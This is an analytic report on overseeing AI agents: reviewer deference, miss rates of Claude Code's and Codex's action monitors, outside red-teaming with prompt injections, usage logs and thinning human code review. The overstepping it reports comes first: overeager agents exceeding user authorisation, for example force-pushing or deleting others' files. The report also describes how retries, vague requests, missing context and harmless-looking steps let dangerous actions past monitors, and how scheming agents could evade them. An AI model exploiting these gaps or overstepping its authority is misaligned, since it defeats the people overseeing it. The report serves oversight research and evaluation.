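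When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Many analysts may have had no opinion until the agent offered one, and for them, following a reasonable suggestion would not mean giving up a view. KIberblick lists some limits of the trial: the agent had instructions to argue for one side, the analysts were new to agriculture, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Without instructions to argue for one side, the agent still picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent would also push most of its users in one direction.

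This is a different problem from fatigue. A tired reviewer overlooks a danger they would recognise when fresh, so fewer flags or more breaks should help. The analysts made only a few decisions in an hour, and neither option was wrong, so there was no error to catch. Adding reviewers would not help much either if they all read the same argument first. Reviewers might do better if they wrote down their own view before seeing the agent's, or if the agent made the best case for each option.

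In a review queue, deference matters most for flagged actions that require judgement, such as an unusually large but plausible purchase, and less for a command that deletes the backups, because the reviewer only has to notice what the command does.

### What 13.6% would mean for the running example

If the two reviewers in the running example caught 13.6% of the 8.3 dangerous actions flagged each day, they would stop about one a day instead of all of them. They would approve the other 7.2. The monitor misses another 1.7, so 8.9 dangerous actions a day would go ahead.

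The organisation would be safer if it had no reviewers and refused every flagged action. Only the 1.7 unflagged dangerous actions would get through, but the organisation would also refuse 400 harmless actions a day, which would cost $20,000 at the earlier figure of $50 each. The 7.2 dangerous actions that reviewers wrongly approve would cost about $72,000 at $10,000 each. Even if reviewers never refused a harmless action, they would have to catch about 77% of the flagged dangerous actions before paying them became cheaper than refusing everything. If each dangerous action did only $1,000 of harm, refusing everything would cost more than having reviewers who approved everything.

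The other experiments give very different answers when their catch rates are put into the same example.

| Source of the catch rate | Share of items that were dangerous | Caught | Stopped per day, of 8.3 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding testers after 50 or more prompts | one item per session | 5% | 0.4 |
| All coding testers | one item per session | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| Volunteers with a short description | 50% | 45% | 3.7 |
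| Supervisors of a simulated assistant, flagged actions only | 70% | 54% | 4.5 |
| Laboratory search for rare tools | 1% | 70% | 5.8 |
| Volunteers with linked evidence | 50% | 76% | 6.3 |

None of these rates applies directly to dedicated reviewers with two minutes per flag. They would probably catch more than testers who wanted to get back to their code, and knowing that a monitor had flagged the action should make them more careful. But only 2% of the actions they reviewed would be dangerous, a far smaller share than in the experiments with volunteers and the simulated assistant, and real dangerous actions are often less obvious than the commands Anthropic chose. Each reviewer would also read 204 flags a day. If each caught 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 flags and 5% of those in the rest, the two reviewers together would stop about two dangerous actions every three days.

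## Tests of automated monitors: how they work and what they miss

Reviewers can refuse a dangerous action only if the monitor flags it. The monitor in the running example misses 17% of dangerous actions, a rate from one test of Claude Code on 52 actions. Miss rates in other tests of the same product range from about 6% to 81%, largely because the tests used different kinds of dangerous action. The rates also depend on what information a monitor receives and which actions it never checks.

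### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the classifier, and users can write rules that let particular commands skip it too. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

For the remaining actions, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, because web pages and files can contain *prompt injections*, instructions planted to hijack an agent. A separate probe scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds anything suspicious.

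The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or switching off logging. It must judge a command by its effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The quick first stage and the careful second stage get the same input and differ only in their final instruction.

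When an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, the classifier checks the handover. Without that check, the subagent's monitor would treat the main agent's instruction as if the user had given it. The classifier checks again when the subagent returns its results, but at that point it can only add a warning.

The 0.4% false positive rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, of which the classifier wrongly blocked about 40. Approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so these false alarms would rarely interrupt anyone. If they occurred independently at this rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks.

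### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. When Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer receives more context than Claude Code's classifier does, including tool outputs and the messages the main agent showed the user. It can also look things up without changing anything, but it does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning.

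In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review left the user 3 requests to answer instead of 720. This reduction depends on how well the sandbox fits the work. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's boundary, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent may write to, rather than having the reviewer keep approving the same requests.

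### Refusals and retries

When either monitor refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar research system, which gives an AI approver a report of a command's effects and keeps the result only if the approver allows it. After a refusal, the agent must choose a safer alternative rather than repeat the same operation in another form.

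Under refusal with retry, an agent whose harmless action is blocked usually needs only one more attempt, and the user doesn't have to do anything. The monitor can therefore be stricter than it could be if every block interrupted someone.

But it also gives an agent several chances to get a dangerous action approved. If a monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, an agent that kept trying would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time, and within twenty attempts 98% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, because most agents change course and a monitor that has refused an action once is more likely than average to refuse it again. A monitor's verdict on the same action can still vary, though. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code's classifier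 judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Both products therefore limit refusals. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews within one turn. At its limit, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts, unless nobody is there to answer them. Sessions started by a script still begin in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If someone switches one to auto mode and it reaches the limit, Claude Code ends the process.

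### The companies' own error rates

Both companies tested their monitors on *overeager* actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would allow. Anthropic used real examples and OpenAI used synthetic ones.

| Test | Cases | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Auto mode: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
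| Auto-review: synthetic overeager actions | not given | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections | not given | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review: MonitoringBench, hard version | not given | 3.9% | – |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

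A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means 9 misses, so $\hat p$ = 9/52 and $n$ = 52. With $z$ = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is 9.4% to 29.7%. In the running example, the monitor would miss between 0.9 and 3 of the 10 dangerous actions each day. The false positive rate is much more certain because the sample is larger. Its interval is 0.3% to 0.5%, or roughly 290 to 540 false alarms a day.

The interval for the miss rate accounts only for sampling error, and there are two reasons to suspect that the true rate is higher than 17%. First, Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are probably also harder for a monitor to catch. Second, Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to compare inputs for the classifier, and a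 monitor usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

OpenAI's figures also need careful reading. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let these added cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. In the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer succeeds if it refuses at least one action in a sequence, which is easier than refusing every dangerous one.

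OpenAI estimated false alarms by checking how often the reviewer approved requests that its employees had already approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This method assumes that every human approval was correct, but testers in the earlier experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so some of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused were probably right to refuse.

### Attacks by outside testers

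Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On these unshared attacks, it caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

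The overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence of real improvement. Neither company gives the number of attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate in normal use could well be higher. Anthropic's classifier did worse on real overeager actions than on synthetic examples of data theft, perhaps because overeager actions look like ordinary work.

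One unresolved question in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) is when a monitor should step in. It can block a risky change as soon as the agent writes it, which stops some work that would never have caused harm, or wait until the agent runs or publishes the change, which leaves fewer chances to stop it.

Anthropic also paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injections in July 2026. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

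This result is misleading as a comparison of monitors. With no monitor, fewer than one in a thousand attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Without a monitor, 137 of the 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

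### Vague requests mistaken for consent

When Anthropic reviewed the dangerous actions its classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

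Two independent tests focused on requests of this kind. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but vague limits, such as cancelling computations or deleting old files. In April, they recorded 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

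Part of the problem was that when the usual command was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that record a system's state. An organisation can narrow this gap by keeping those files outside the project directory, where the classifier does review edits.

In November, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a monitor. Claude Code's monitor approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The products can't be ranked by these percentages, because each monitor judged its own agent's actions, and with only 24 cases the confidence interval for Claude Code runs from 35% to 72%. If the monitor in the running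 example missed 54% of dangerous actions, the lowest of the three rates, more than 5 of the 10 each day would never reach a reviewer.

Most of these misses came from missing information rather than a failure to understand what was available. In one request, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The test's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. A careful person with the same information could not have known the rules either, though they could have asked.

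Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
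| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the monitors were distinguishing the actions better and not just blocking more. The agents also improved when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated from the start. None of the 384 runs produced an unauthorised action, and Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Stating the limits clearly helped far more in this test than any change to the monitor. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete. Users in a hurry would leave some limits out, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken limits.

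Some misses remained because Codex's reviewer weighs how well the user has authorised an action against how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it blocked all 46 actions that it rated as poorly authorised and high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Weighing harm this way is close to standard decision theory, but it can let an agent delete a colleague's files against the user's instructions if the loss looks minor.

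Other misses occurred because the monitor lacked information. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common set of instructions. The models missed 60% of wrongful cancellations when they were given the limits but no tool outputs, and 4% when the outputs were included. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier cannot determine where such a number came from, and accepts this in order to keep prompt injections away from the classifier. The facts that Anthropic added after Apollo's tests partly address this problem. For example, the classifier now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

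A more capable monitor did not reliably help. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, stronger models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions. But on the vague requests, a stronger OpenAI model approved 82 of the 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 77 for the default. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the model had declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

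### What the companies say their monitors do not cover

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. During testing, both people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also say that it does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A scheming agent could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

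Anthropic designed its auto mode classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. Anthropic expects the classifier to work also against a misaligned agent whose action breaks one of the rules, even if the agent conceals its reasons. The classifier would miss an agent whose individual actions all look harmless. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise run agents with no checks, but possibly worse for those who review every action carefully.

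To catch such agents, both companies point to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported, based on the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

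### Whether a similar model is an independent check

In the versions Yang and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 checked Claude Sonnet 5.5, one GPT-5 model checked another, and Qwen 3.7 Max checked itself. A monitor that closely resembles the agent might approve a dangerous action for the same reason the agent proposed it.

OpenAI argues for this arrangement because it separates two roles. The main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat getting approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic makes its classifier somewhat independent of the agent by withholding the agent's explanations. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool outputs.

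*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a second model's review is trustworthy only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable answer and came from a different provider. The first two conditions matter even when the third is met, since a check of the paper's own software found that a review cancelled partway through could still count as completed.

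The best direct evidence concerns programming errors, not dangerous actions. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems. Codex's own drafts passed 71.6% of the time. Its pass rate rose to 84.5% when it reviewed its own work and to 89.7% when Claude did. Self-review therefore gave Codex about 70% of the gain it got from Claude's review. The difference between the two reviewers was only six problems, and Claude may just be better at this kind of problem. Claude's drafts gained nothing from review by either model, which suggests that using a different provider's model isn't enough to make a review useful.

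The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from Claude agents, so the 17% miss rate already includes some of the effect of any blind spots that the Claude agent and the Claude monitor share. A test that uses attacks written by outsiders does not measure this effect, and could make a monitor look safer than it is when it oversees its own company's agent.

An organisation could add a second monitor from another company and flag anything that either one flags. If each missed 17% of dangerous actions independently, together they would miss 2.9%, or 0.3 a day in the running example instead of 1.7. If they missed exactly the same actions, the second monitor would catch nothing more. Adding it could also nearly double the false alarms to about 800 a day, far more than the two reviewers can read. To find out whether the second monitor is worthwhile, the organisation would have to run both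 on the same dangerous actions and count how many get past both. A second company's monitor would have helped little with the vague requests that Yang and colleagues studied, because no model from any company had the missing rules.

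## Usage records: how people oversee agents in practice

Experiments and tests use actions that researchers already know to be dangerous or safe. Usage logs cover far more decisions, made by people doing their own work, but they record only people's answers, not whether those answers were right. Many of the published statistics come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe.

### A 97% approval rate

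Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this. In the running example, one action in 10,000 is dangerous, so a perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99%. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading any, would approve 97% and catch 3% of the dangerous actions. Users probably made most of the refusals in the logs because they wanted the work done another way, not because the action was dangerous.

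Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they do push back on some requests. But rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and a plan describes the whole task in plain language, while a prompt shows one command in the middle of it. Fully attentive users would also reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands if those were the shares that needed changing.

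Separate refusal rates for dangerous and harmless commands would be better evidence, because only people who read the prompts should refuse dangerous commands much more often. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. The two groups did different work, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some testers were reading. A company could get a cleaner figure by running its monitor silently in sessions with approval prompts, then checking how often people refuse the commands it would have blocked. Recording how long people take to answer would also help, because someone who approves a long script within one second can't have read it.

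### Switching the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow every shell command. Many more allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic reports 5% for the first kind and 43% for the second, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Between about a quarter and a half of users had therefore given the agent practically unlimited permission.

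Sixty-two percent of users had also bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other sessions and none in these, their overall catch rate would be about 10%, and lower still if you counted the commands that their own rules let through. The loss of oversight matters less if some of the bypassed sessions ran on disposable machines where little could go wrong, as they may have.

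### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users did so in around 9%.

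In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each action but keep watching, and intervene when something goes wrong. They may instead have stopped supervising, with interruptions rising for other reasons. For example, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people interrupt more on harder tasks. Anthropic mentions this possibility itself.

The rise in interruptions may not mean that users intervene more often, because someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt. If a user refuses 3% of prompts, a turn with five prompts has a 14% chance of at least one refusal. A user who stopped approving each action and went from interrupting 5% of turns to 9% could therefore be intervening less often than before.

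People also seem to interrupt agents more to direct their work than to prevent damage. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the other categories, users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. No category was for preventing damage, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

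Watching also works only when there is enough time to step in. A person can interrupt an agent that drifts in the wrong direction over ten minutes, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Some agents run unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

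Both of Anthropic's trends are averages over users with similar experience, so they do not show that the same people auto-approve and interrupt. The most experienced users were also unusually active and may have worked differently from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably stepped in less because the agent needed less help. Interruption counts can therefore rise or fall without any change in how closely people watch. The records show that experienced users still check on the agent at least sometimes, but they give little reason to think that those users would stop a dangerous action in time.

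Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help only if they come at the right moments, which Anthropic did not establish, and each question takes some of people's attention away from everything else.

### How many actions are irreversible

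In the same study, Claude examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public interface, and judged that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found signs of at least one safeguard for 80% of the calls and of some human involvement for 73%. Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because a manual check showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

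At 0.8%, the running example would have 800 irreversible actions a day. If they were spread at random, about a third of its 50-action tasks would contain at least one. Reviewing all 800 would take almost 27 hours and require four reviewers instead of two, not counting the time needed for other flags. Irreversibility alone is therefore too broad a criterion for mandatory review, since it covers every meeting reminder an agent sends.

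The estimate may not carry over to other agents. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that make hundreds of small file edits count for more than agents that make a few payments. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. An agent that mostly writes to customers would have a much higher share of actions that can't be undone. Some of the calls may have been simulations. Claude also judged from the conversation whether someone could undo an action, which often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a backup exists.

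### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under approval prompts and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

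Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for reached at least that severity in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is the only published comparison of the two arrangements on real work. The direction of the difference matches the experiment with testers, but its size is much less certain.

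The percentages are shares of flagged sessions. The rate of harm among all sessions also depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the overall rate of harm would be the same under both arrangements. A difference is plausible because auto mode sessions can run longer and so contain more that could trigger a flag. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

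Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause severe harm. Suppose that severe harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of the others, whatever the mode. The two modes would then be equally safe, but Anthropic's figures would still arise if production work made up 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions. That would be a very large difference in the type of work, so users' choice of mode probably explains only part of the gap.

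Other differences between the groups could bias the comparison, but the direction is less clear. Companies that adopted auto mode early may have had better protection in general. Gusto, for instance, sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that runs its own checks. But a longer session has more chances for something to go wrong, so the gap per action could be wider than the gap per session. Many users also had rules that let commands run without a prompt. If the manual group includes their sessions, part of the 6.3% is harm from actions that no person saw.

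Using a model as the grader probably favours auto mode. The classifier has already blocked the actions it recognised as harmful and unrequested, so auto mode sessions contain only the harm it misjudged, often because it treated a vague request as consent. A similar model that reads the same conversation later may make the same mistake. Manual sessions don't pass through the classifier, so they still contain the harm that models easily recognise. This bias could explain the whole gap only if the grader missed 62% of the harmful auto mode sessions and none of the harmful manual ones, but a smaller bias is plausible. People could measure it by grading a sample of sessions themselves, with every sign of the mode removed.

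Anthropic could make a better comparison using the change of default that began on 14 August, when new sessions on individual and team plans started switching to auto mode but enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how harm per session changed in each group would avoid much of the bias that comes from users choosing their own mode.

### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The count adds together the hours of subagents working in parallel, excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. At six to one, the average employee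 has 240 hours of agent work to oversee each week.

The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | all |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | all |
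| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

Much of this output is routine, and nobody needs to read all of it. But an engineer who safely ignored 90% of it would still need more than a working week to read the rest. That estimate assumes 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for reading prose, and checking code takes longer.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. This presumably includes time when an agent had finished its task and was waiting for the next one, so the figure does not measure delay in a review queue. An agent that never had to wait could do up to five times as much work in the same session, and its user would have up to five times as much to check.

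Employees have responded by managing their agents more. The share of sessions devoted to work such as planning for other agents, reviewing them or building dashboards rose from 10% to 22%. One team tried an agent that triages requests from other agents. One difficulty is that agents don't convey urgency well. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box in the same tone as for a bleeding finger. A queue that puts urgent flags first therefore can't rely on the agents to identify them.

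### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what happens to review as output grows. The researchers followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21. The company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

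| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes also tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. By the end, they roughly equaled the company's entire output in early 2025.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and they approved most of the extra changes without comment, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading. Among changes that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 at the peak and around 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell because more changes bypassed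 human reviewers, and the reviewers did not get faster.

Other organisations show a similar, milder trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46%. If changes have also become longer, as they did at He and colleagues' company, the rate per line exaggerates the fall.

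Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly at the company in He and colleagues' study. Similarly, Anthropic's staff study found that agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than handwritten code that the same person had committed to the same directory in the same month.

One explanation is that the shift did little harm, either because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch or because the human reviews that disappeared had rarely caught much. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They warn that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems do not lead to reversals.

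That caution is justified because someone has to notice a defect before reversing it, and fewer people were reading the code. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, which AI makes easier. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, though He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the bugs were new. When they checked whether bug fixes followed AI-written changes unusually often, they found that new features followed about as often. But the check covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired.

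In the study, AI-written changes were about six percentage points less likely to be reversals. This means that developers seldom used AI to write a reversal. The figure doesn't measure how often developers reversed changes that AI had written.

Reversals are an especially poor measure of rare, serious failures. Suppose developers reverse 2% of changes, and 0.1% of changes have a serious security flaw. If the share with such flaws doubled and developers found and reversed every additional flawed change, the reversal rate would rise only to 2.1%. If they found none of the additional flaws, it would not rise. The company's records therefore show clearly that human review became thinner, but not whether dangerous changes got through as a result.

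## Government payments: checks before and after the money goes out

Public payment systems have let most transactions through without human review for decades, and they publish estimates of what their errors cost. Medicare, which covers Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people, is one of the largest. Its fee-for-service programme pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers for each service or item they provide. Private contractors processed over 1.1 billion of the programme's claims in fiscal year 2023 and paid out about $431.5 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

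Medicare pays by default partly because the law sets a deadline for payment. A contractor must pay a *clean claim*, one that follows all the rules and needs no further investigation, within 30 days of receiving it or pay the provider interest.

Cost is another reason. The average claim is worth about $390, and about 6.6% of the programme's spending is *improper*, meaning Medicare should not have paid, paid the wrong amount, or lacks the documents to tell. A perfect review of an average claim would therefore prevent about $26 of improper payment. In 2013 and 2014, Medicare paid one group of reviewers an average of $158 per claim, according to *Medicare* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. These figures come from different years, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Human review pays for itself only when reviewers choose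 claims well. The same reviewers found an average of $2,278 in improper payments per claim because they picked expensive claims that were likely to contain errors.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a doctor records a patient's heartbeat with a full electrocardiogram and bills Medicare. The doctor must already have enrolled in the programme, which involves checks on licences and past misconduct. The claim goes electronically to the contractor for that region, whose software runs a series of automatic checks called *edits*:

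1. The first edits check that the claim is complete, that the dates make sense, and that the details of the patient and the doctor are valid.
2. The next edits look for duplicates. The software rejects exact copies and sends near-copies to more complex edits or to a person. Two similar claims can both be correct if, for example, the doctor treated the left knee and then the right.
3. A further set of over 4.5 million edits looks for services that do not belong together and for unlikely quantities. If the doctor also billed for a short rhythm strip, the software would refuse that item because it is part of the full electrocardiogram. Another edit would stop a claim for trimming 13 toenails.
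4. Where Medicare has a written coverage policy, the software checks whether the diagnosis justifies the service.

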